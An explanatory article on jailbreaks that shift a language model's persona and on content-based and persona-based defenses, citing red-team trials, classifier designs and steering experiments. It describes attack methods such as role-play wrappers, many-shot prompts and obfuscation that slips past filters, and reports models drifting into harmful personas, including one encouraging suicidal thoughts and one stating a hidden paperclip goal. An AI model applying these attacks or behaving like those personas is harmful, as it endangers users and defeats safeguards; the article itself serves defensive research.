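# Jailbreaks that change a model's persona: content defenses, persona defenses and the source of the harm

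## How a prompt can change the character a model plays

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safety training is meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks hide the harmful request in a code or a puzzle. Persona-inducing jailbreaks leave the request in plain words and shift the model away from the helpful, harmless character that its developers trained it to play. The user can assign the model a role, draw it into a part over a long conversation, or fill the prompt with examples of an assistant that does whatever anyone asks.

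These attacks are hard to classify because a user initiates the harm, but the model that carries it out no longer behaves like the one the company released. Researchers disagree about whether a defense should monitor the harmful subject matter, the character, or the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

### Many characters, one default

During pre-training, developers train a large language model to predict text by continuing documents of every sort, from novels and speeches to forum threads and computer code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay for the AI company Anthropic, that predicting such documents well takes some understanding of the people in them. In one of their examples, a man's former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job that he is secretly seeking himself. To write what he does next, the model has to represent something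 of his motives. From here on, "persona" means the character a model is playing at a given moment, as seen in how it describes itself and behaves.

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, plays no fixed character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot built on such a model to an improvisational actor. The chatbot starts with a range of characters that would fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the dialogue continues.

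Developers then post-train the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it until the Assistant's lines are helpful, accurate and harmless. The resulting default character is called the Assistant persona. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes two kinds of training examples for this: sample refusals for the model to imitate, and pairs of answers in which the harmless one is labelled as better. The paper also cites evidence that the effect of this training is shallow. In one study, most of the effect was on the first few tokens (word fragments) of the answer. This protection is thin because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

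After post-training, a model can still play characters other than the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and compared the models' internal activity in each role. The activity varied most along the axis named in the title, which runs from Assistant-like roles to un-Assistant-like ones. They concluded that post-training moves a model toward one region of this space of characters "but only loosely tethers" it there.

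It is an open question how much of a model's behavior this picture explains. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not continue a document that opened as instructions for making anthrax, and changed the subject every time, even though nothing in the input set up a conversation with an Assistant. So some refusal occurs even when the model isn't writing the Assistant's lines. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes.

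### One request by three routes

Suppose a user makes a request, R, for instructions that would help someone hurt other people. The model refuses when the user asks outright.

The simplest way to change the character a model plays is to assign it a role or set a fictional scene. The user tells the model that it is a certain kind of person in a certain situation, then gives it R. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested this attack under controlled conditions in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They took harmful requests from existing safety tests and surrounded each with a "roleplay wrapper" made of a persona, a scenario and a closing set of task rules. They included or left out each part to make eight versions of the prompt, all with identical wording for the request. A part that had little effect alone could have much more when the others were present. The attack doesn't depend on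 any single phrase, so it is hard to block with a list of suspicious phrases.

The character can also change over several turns, so that R arrives late. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) collected 1,364 attacking conversations, mostly in Italian, from 48 students who tried to break a small model. The conversations averaged about three adversarial prompts each. In such attacks, each step can look harmless while the harmful intent builds up. The character can also change without an attacker. Lu and colleagues found that coding questions kept models in the Assistant persona, while emotional confessions, or pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature, moved them out of it. In related tests that Anthropic describes, the first turn assigned a role and later turns made harmful requests. The further the first turn had moved a model from the Assistant,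 the more likely it was to comply, though some distant characters still refused.

An assigned persona's effect on safety can also fade during a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with an assigned persona at first answered harmful queries more often than unmodified models, then moved back toward the ordinary rate of refusal as the dialogue went on. Lu and colleagues started with the Assistant instead of an assigned role, and found that it slipped over time. Both findings are what one would expect if models do not keep to any character very firmly.

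The last route assigns no role. Language models can pick up a pattern from their input without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker exploits this ability by filling a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and putting R at the end. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes tests with up to 256 such exchanges, enough to override the model's training to refuse. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) defines the examples as showing the "assistant" persona in its jailbroken state, and finds that their effect grows with their number along a regular curve. It is less clear than with an assigned role whether the model has taken on a new character or is only copying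 a pattern.

R is the same sentence each time, and any person or filter can read it. Only the context changes, which may be a role and a scene, an earlier conversation, or many precedents.

Attacks that disguise the request change R itself and need not change the character. The attacker may encode R, swap its letters for look-alikes, turn it into an image, or hide it in a mathematics problem whose solution requires the forbidden answer. The Assistant may be as well-meaning as ever but fail to recognize what it is helping with. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which catalogues attack techniques, makes a similar distinction. It classes a persona set-up and planted examples of compliance as "augmentations", which strengthen an attack without containing the harmful request, and lists encodings separately as ways to obscure the request. Another kind of attack uses strings of apparent gibberish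 that a computer search has found to break a model. Marks and colleagues suspect that these exploit something like a software bug, since it is hard to see why such a string would make a compliant character more plausible.

In practice, attackers combine techniques, so the distinction between disguising a request and changing the model's persona applies to methods more than to whole attacks. It still matters for defense, because a defender has to uncover a disguised request, while a persona-inducing jailbreak leaves the request in the open. The defender then has to work out why a model that would normally refuse the request doesn't.

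The usual score for a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of automated persona attacks in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. Their attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.5% in OpenAI's GPT-4, and reached 61.0% in Anthropic's Claude 2 and 35.9% in the open model Vicuna. The automatic grader missed about a third of the harmful answers, so the true rates were probably higher.

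### Reading and changing the state of a model

Much of the evidence about these attacks comes from inside the models, and it needs a small vocabulary.

As a model processes text, each layer of its network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The persona state is the pattern of activations that goes with the persona the model is playing.

Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which one property varies, such as how harmful a request is or how Assistant-like the current character is. Researchers commonly find a direction by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports directions that control a model's character traits.

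A projection is a number that measures how far a model's current activations lie along a direction. If h is the list of activations and d is a direction of length one, the projection is the dot product h · d, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Tracking the projection over a conversation can show a model leaving its usual character before any harmful answer appears.

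Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. The activations h become h + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. Steering tests whether a direction causes a behavior, while a projection can only show that the two go together. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering one of Meta's open Llama models toward a compliant persona cut its refusals on 313 test prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona direction from a late layer brought refusals back to 96.8%, and removing a random direction had no effect. Some of the outputs that replaced refusals were degenerate text rather than harmful answers.

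Experiments like these need access to a model's internals, so outside researchers mostly run them on models whose weights anyone can download. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026. Published measurements mostly don't show whether the same directions have the same effects in those systems.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, so its effect carries over to every later conversation, while a prompt's effect lasts only as long as the prompt stays in the model's context.

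Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after a model gets narrow bad examples, in fine-tuning or in the prompt. In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming tasks, and it began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious in other ways, so training on the code makes the Assistant more like that person. As support, they cite a variant in which the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The same code then no longer produced the broad effect, presumably because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

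### Misuse, misalignment and the cases between them

Input-triggered harm is harm a model does because a user's input requested or provoked it. Model-originated harm comes from the model's own dispositions, without a user requesting it.

Safety frameworks make a similar distinction, but base it on intent. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing such harm. They summarize what drives each risk as "The user is an adversary" and "The AI is an adversary". Their other two categories are mistakes and structural risks, in which neither party means harm. They propose to counter misuse by blocking access to dangerous abilities through refusal training, monitoring and limits on who may use the system. For misalignment, they propose better oversight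 during training and, if that fails, security measures that treat the model like an untrusted insider.

Their plan lists role-play and many-shot jailbreaks under misuse, next to the trick with the mathematics problem. That seems right for R, since a person wanted harmful instructions and went to some trouble to get them. But their definition of misalignment complicates this classification. In their sense, a system "knows" that it is causing harm if the harmful output has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the system or its training. It counts even if the model could not put it into words, so long as a simple classifier could detect it in the activations. A measurable persona state that makes the model answer R appears to qualify, so the same event would count as both misuse by the user and misalignment of the model.

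Other cases fit neither description well. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues ran, a simulated user in emotional distress talked with Llama 3.3 70B at length. The model drifted away from the Assistant persona, took the role of a romantic companion, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The user was not an adversary and gave no harmful instruction, so this was not misuse. Calling the model an adversary would also be odd, because it behaves acceptably in most conversations and went wrong in one that pulled it out of character. By the definitions above, the harm is input-triggered because the user's messages provoked it, but it also looks model-originated because nobody requested it.

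The Google DeepMind team allows for such overlap, writing that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For mixed cases, they advise combining the defenses from each area involved. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious human to help steal its weights. A persona-inducing jailbreak reverses the roles, because a malicious human prompts the model to play a misaligned character. Giarrusso and colleagues describe jailbreaking in general as manipulating a model into misalignment, which leaves no distinction between misuse and misalignment in these cases.

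If the altered character does nothing harmful beyond answering R, the damage is limited to harmful requests, and a monitor that checks requests and answers for dangerous material has a fair chance of catching it. A character with bad dispositions of its own could also give sabotaged advice in reply to an innocent question, where a monitor looking for dangerous topics would find little to flag.

### Three views of the right defense

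One view is that defenders should guard against harmful content. A content-keyed defense reacts to harmful subject matter in the request, the answer or the model's internal representation of them, regardless of who is speaking. The example of R shows the appeal of this approach, because R is readable on every route. Giarrusso and colleagues see a weakness in long conversations, where labels based on harmful content give little warning of the intermediate steps that steer the model.

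Others want to hold the persona steady with a defense that responds to which character the model is playing, whatever the subject. Such a defense could in principle detect the romantic companion persona before the conversation turned to suicide, which a list of forbidden requests would not do. But not every character far from the Assistant is dangerous, and people have good reasons to ask a model to write a villain's dialogue or play an opponent so they can practice an argument.

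Another proposal is persona-invariant refusal, in which a model refuses a given harmful request equally often whatever persona the prompt sets up. The model could then play a villain and still decline the request. Results from Chowdhury and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. In successful attacks, the internal contrast between harmful requests and matched harmless ones stayed strong at the request itself but weakened where the answer begins. If that holds generally, the model still detects the harm, and defenses need to repair the link between detecting it and refusing.

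The views differ on questions that experiments can test. Content defenses make the most sense if harmful subjects stay recognizable under any persona and the new character does no harm beyond what users request. The case for persona defenses is stronger if the character behaves badly in ways nobody asked for. Making refusal independent of the character requires that the two can be separated, but the Llama steering result shows how closely they can be linked, since pushing the model toward one persona nearly eliminated refusal.

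All three proposals also have to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Persistent Personas?* found that, in the opening turns of a conversation, models with an assigned persona were more likely than models without one both to answer harmful queries and to refuse harmless ones.

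## The case for guarding the content

Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous whether the model writes them as the Assistant, as a rogue chemist in a story, or after 256 compliant answers. Supporters of content defenses conclude that developers can leave the persona alone and check the model's inputs and outputs.

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs an answer that contains information they can use. A persona-inducing jailbreak usually leaves both the request and the answer in plain words. A separate program that checks this text has not adopted the persona, so whatever made the model comply need not affect the check. The developer then doesn't have to work out why the model complied or foresee every persona that might make it comply.

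The claim most open to doubt is that the check stays unaffected, because the checker is usually a language model too and the attacker's text is part of its input. But the checker has a much narrower job, producing a score instead of a reply, so a role-play prompt has fewer ways to affect its output.

If the argument is right, role-play should do little better against a good filter than asking outright. Many-shot prompts should do especially badly, because each added example gives the filter more harmful text to detect. The attacks that still succeed should mostly disguise the request or the answer.

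### From a written list to a running filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such filters. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and forbid. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not (Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). One version of the list forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemical weapons, and allows topics ranging from school chemistry to cooking and cleaning products. The allowed topics are essential for limiting over-refusal because they give the classifier examples of harmless questions close to forbidden ones.

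A model without safety training then generates requests and answers for every category. The developers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns. The classifier therefore trains on the same harmful content in many different settings, always with the same label.

The 2025 system uses two classifiers. The input classifier scores the prompt, and its training also covers prompts that try to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token t, it estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The training procedure minimizes this loss:

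L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate p_t moves away from y. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. During training, p_t gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far in the answer, because in use a single high score is enough for the filter to end the answer.

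A filter that runs during generation could still stop an answer too late. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, Sharma and colleagues found 117 answers that already contained harmful information when the output classifier stopped them.

### Attacks on the first version

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype (red teaming) and look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best single report contained fully detailed answers to five.

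The participants tried role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, short runs of examples, and many kinds of disguise. Sharma and colleagues don't give a success rate for each technique, but they report that the highest-scoring attacks mostly reworded the harmful question to look innocent or drew out very long answers, whose length earned points from the automatic grader. The successful attacks did not include many-shot jailbreaking or "God-Mode", another well-known jailbreak that leaves the harmful intent explicit, although many-shot jailbreaking works on unguarded models. These results are close to what the content argument predicts.

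A public trial in February 2025 fits the prediction less well. Over seven days, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists role-play among the most successful strategies, along with ciphers and replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones. Participants often set up the role-play in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation.

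The company doesn't say whether role-play ever worked without disguised wording. Role-play may have served mainly to support the disguise, since a fictional scene can give the model a reason to call a poison by a harmless name. If so, the argument for guarding the content would still be reasonably strong. It would be much weaker if a role-play attack got a plainly worded harmful answer past the output classifier, because the classifier exists to stop such answers.

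The classifiers reduced harmful answers from these attacks far more than safety training did. On a sample of the red teamers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safety training, probably because the red teamers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use to them.

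The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a usable product. An improved version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more compute. The paper's thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, and its evidence for the improved version comes from automated tests.

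Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the choice of target on his blog, arguing that an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the choice by calculating the odds of completing a process in which many steps must all succeed. They assume that a non-expert using an unguarded model completes each step 95% of the time, and that with the filters the same person gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail on the rest, where the chance of success is 50%. Over 50 steps, the filters cut the chance of completing the process roughly 100,000-fold.

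Most of that factor comes from assuming the steps are independent. A real attacker could ask follow-up questions and recover from a mistake, as the paper acknowledges. The argument also helps little where one answer is enough to do damage, and Willison's objection seems right for those cases.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two ways around the 2025 design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of the forbidden request through harmless material, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in metaphors or code words that look innocent to a classifier that sees only the answer. Both attacks disguise the content, which is what we would expect of methods that survive a filter if the argument is right.

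Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. A filter that forces attackers to disguise their requests is therefore useful even when it fails to stop them, though the gap between the two figures suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

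The main fix is an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it. Each check took about 50% more compute, so the team added a small classifier as a first stage. It screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because it doesn't refuse anything.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the guarded model's own activations. In its simplest form, it computes

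p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a learned direction, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. This is essentially a projection with a cut-off. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. Running it costs almost nothing, because the model has already computed the activations. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

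Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. This measure partly addresses Willison's objection.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
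|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and credible, but the gain in security is less certain than it appears in the table. Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the 2025 design's rate, that many attempts would have yielded between three and four on average. If attempts were independent, a system with the 2025 rate would still yield one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models. The bounty program found no universal jailbreak of the earlier two-stage version, but experts working outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

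The new design also accounts for little of the drop in refusals. The paper compares the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the paper's rebuilt copy of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%.

Using a probe somewhat complicates the argument for content defenses. Unlike a separate classifier, a probe uses activations from the model that is playing the role, so it works only if harmful content produces a recognizable pattern in those activations whatever the persona. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers, attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for role-play attacks.

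### Interrupting the harmful answer inside the model

An earlier method relied on a similar assumption and changed the model itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that the internal activity behind a harmful answer would break down before the answer was finished. They reasoned that this activity is the same whichever attack produces it. If so, the training would interrupt a harmful answer whether the model gave it as a villain or as a jailbroken Assistant.

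The training uses two sets of text. One holds harmful answers, which the researchers often presented without the requests so that the model's habit of refusing would not get in the way. The other holds ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals to preserve. The method compares the activations of the model in training, h_new, with those of a frozen copy of the original, h_old, on the same text. It minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

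L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)), on harmful text

L_retain = ‖h_old − h_new‖, on harmless text

The cosine measures how closely two lists of activations point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The first loss, for rerouting, pushes the activations for harmful text to a right angle with their old direction. The second is the distance between the old and new activations for harmless text, and minimizing it preserves harmless behavior. Training starts with most of the weight on the rerouting loss and moves toward weighting the two equally. The rerouted model tends to produce incoherent text or a refusal instead of the harmful answer.

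On Meta's Llama 3 8B, average attack success across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The success rate of jailbreaks written by people fell from 8.3% to zero on Llama and from 77.4% to 6.8% on the weaker Mistral 7B. Scores on ability tests dropped by less than 1%. But Llama's refusal rate on a sample of everyday conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which is much worse for ordinary users than the ability tests suggest.

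A month later, Schwinn (2024) broke the protected models every time in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. His attack directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens, and the adjusted numbers don't have to correspond to real words. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% success for an attack of this type on Llama. The attack requires access to the model's weights, and Schwinn noted that the result might not carry over to more realistic attacks. The result is little evidence about role-play through a chat window, but it shows that the training had left the model able to write harmful answers, which matters a lot for open models that anyone can download.

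In the original experiments, models trained on one category of harm were less well protected against others, especially unrelated ones. The experiments also covered only single-turn conversations, which leaves out attacks that change the model's character gradually.

### Filters in use, and the problem of dual-use knowledge

By 2026, content filters had become the main difference between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of Anthropic's strongest model. When Fable 5 launched in June, its safeguards sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and was offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According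 to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two-stage filtering, starting with a fast filter that checks whether the subject is biology.

Filters like these can be updated without retraining the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported in July that a new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that led to recent US export controls. But the first filters had let a serious technique through, which shows the weakness of the approach.

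Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a virus, and the text may not show which of them wrote it. A stricter filter blocks more of the researchers' questions. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model's greater hacking ability called for a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, so the filters would continue to block some harmless uses. The new filters still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and they let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.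 The company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

Content defenses can address the dual-use problem by checking the person as well as the text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programs through which organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted version. This approach also makes sense for persona attacks, because a filter can't determine whether a user who claims to be a virologist is telling the truth or setting up a role. An application process can check the claim outside the conversation.

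Even so, the company recently judged its filters inadequate for its next models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers use and how they test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

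### Harm outside the list

A classifier built from a list of harmful content covers only what is on the list. For example, the chemical-weapons constitution in Sharma and colleagues lists phishing scams, ransomware and the planning of a school shooting as content the classifier should let through, because they are harmful but don't involve chemistry. A role-play prompt asking for a phishing scam would pass this filter by design, leaving only the model's refusal training to stop it.

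Supporters can reply that developers could write more lists, which is fairly easy because they can change the constitution and generate new training data without labelling examples by hand. However, each addition creates more borderline cases, and so more over-refusal. Starting with weapons that could kill thousands of people is reasonable, but it leaves most uses of persona-inducing jailbreaks outside the strongest protection.

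An attacker can also divide a forbidden task into questions that are each harmless on their own. An exchange classifier helps when the questions appear in the same conversation, but if the attacker spreads them over several accounts, no single exchange contains the forbidden content.

Other harmful responses don't involve a forbidden subject. A filter for the encouragement of suicide might have caught the last messages from Llama's romantic companion persona, but not the long drift that led to them. To catch sabotaged advice, such as a recommendation of the wrong medicine, a checker would have to judge whether the advice was sound, which is much harder than recognizing its subject. Sharma and colleagues suggest that constitutions could be extended to threats from misaligned models, but they tested them only on requests for dangerous knowledge.

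A defender of content filters can accept all this and reply that bad advice is a separate problem and that developers need separate tools for it. The strength of that reply depends on how often a jailbroken character gives such advice unasked.

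## The case for keeping the model in its usual character

A model has the same chemistry knowledge when it refuses R as the Assistant and when it answers R as a rogue chemist. Supporters of persona defenses conclude that the attack succeeds because a different character is answering. They argue that a defender should detect and undo the change of character, because the Assistant will then refuse R as it does when a user asks outright.

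A defense that keeps the model in its usual character doesn't need a list of forbidden subjects. A model that stays in the Assistant persona should refuse to write a phishing scam just as it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and it should give medical advice with the Assistant's usual care.

Researchers can test this argument on a model's internal state. If the argument is correct, a persona-inducing jailbreak would move the persona state away from its usual position, and moving it back would restore safe behavior. The model would also do more harm the further its persona state was from the Assistant.

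### Training as the selection of a character

This view rests on what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. According to this theory, post-training draws out and refines one of the many characters a model has already learned, and that character's traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. If so, the Assistant refuses a harmful request because of the kind of character it is, and we should expect some of the model's other characters to answer it.

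Marks and colleagues think that the model fills out the Assistant's character with material from the humans and fictional AIs in its training text. Some of the evidence comes from behavior that developers had no reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip production is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

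Later experiments support the idea more directly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studied models trained on stories about contrasting pairs of characters, one of them more like an AI assistant than the other. When a trigger for the contrasting behavior came up in a conversation, the model behaved like the more assistant-like character. It did so even in its first reply, though less often than in longer conversations. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers took directions for character traits from a base model early in pre-training and found that they could still steer the fully trained chat model. Post-training apparently works with characters the model has already learned.

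Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. At one extreme, the network might have goals of its own and only play the Assistant, in which case a steady character would not guarantee safety. At the other, the network might simply run the character, as an operating system runs a program. They also note that post-training creates some internal features that the base model lacked. In one study they cite, these made up less than 1% of the features, but some of them relate to refusal. Refusal may therefore depend partly on mechanisms that post-training added, and these needn't belong to any character.

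Even if the theory is right, a defender still has to find the Assistant persona in a model's activations.

### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

Lu and colleagues began with the 275 roles, which they drew up with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. For each role, they used five prompts that told a model to play it and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers. They wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. A separate model then judged whether each answer fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all.

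The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the answers that expressed the role. This average is called a role vector, a list of numbers that represents the model playing that role. A role could have two vectors, one for full role-play and one for partial, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions, or components, accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. This is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions.

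The first component looked much the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, while the later components differed more.

The analysis used only the role vectors, so nothing forced the default Assistant to have a special position. When the researchers projected the Assistant's average activations onto the components, they lay about 3% of the way from one end of the first component, and between 27% and 50% of the way in on the other leading components. The direction that best separates a model's characters therefore also separates the default character from most of the rest.

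Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by a simpler calculation, which they repeated at every layer:

v = (mean activations of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully played role vectors)

The higher the projection on v, the more the model's activity resembles that of the default Assistant rather than role-play. At the middle layer, the cosine between v and the first component was above 0.71 in each model. The team recommends the difference of means because the first component might represent something else in another model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component didn't clearly pick out Assistant-like characters.

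The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. The researchers steered two base models along it and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end produced more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. This fits the persona selection model, since it suggests that post-training built the Assistant from helpful human characters. Role vectors from the base and chat versions of Gemma were also nearly identical, but this is weaker evidence because both versions were processing the same answers, which the chat version had written. The result shows that the two versions represent a character similarly, but not that they would play it similarly.

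The axis may measure style as well as identity. Its Assistant end is associated with traits such as being transparent and grounded, and its far end with being enigmatic and dramatic, so a low reading could partly reflect a change of style. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only for measurement, and notes that a direction can move a model along such an axis simply because it lies at a small angle to it. The experiment includes a control for this effect. The caution applies to any claim that one particular direction makes a model the Assistant.

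### Steering toward the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it in both directions. They first gave the models 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered somewhat away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When steered to the extreme, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical and theatrical prose whatever the role. The axis therefore influences whether a model still identifies itself as an AI while playing a role.

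The team next took 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question, covering 44 categories of harm, from the jailbreaks that Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues developed in 2023. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful with the persona prompt, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. An automatic judge scored the answers, and its scores matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

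The gap is huge, but it overstates how often a persona overcame a refusal, because some of the questions are harmless without the persona. One pair combines the persona of a business owner known for evading taxes with a question about how to reduce overhead costs. A model that gets only the question has nothing to refuse and gives ordinary business advice. In such pairs, the persona both makes the question harmful and makes the model willing to help. These pairs differ from the example of R, where the request is harmful on any reading.

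Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist without steering, it recommended vandalism and cyberattacks to disrupt businesses. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers a little, though the rate had little room to rise.

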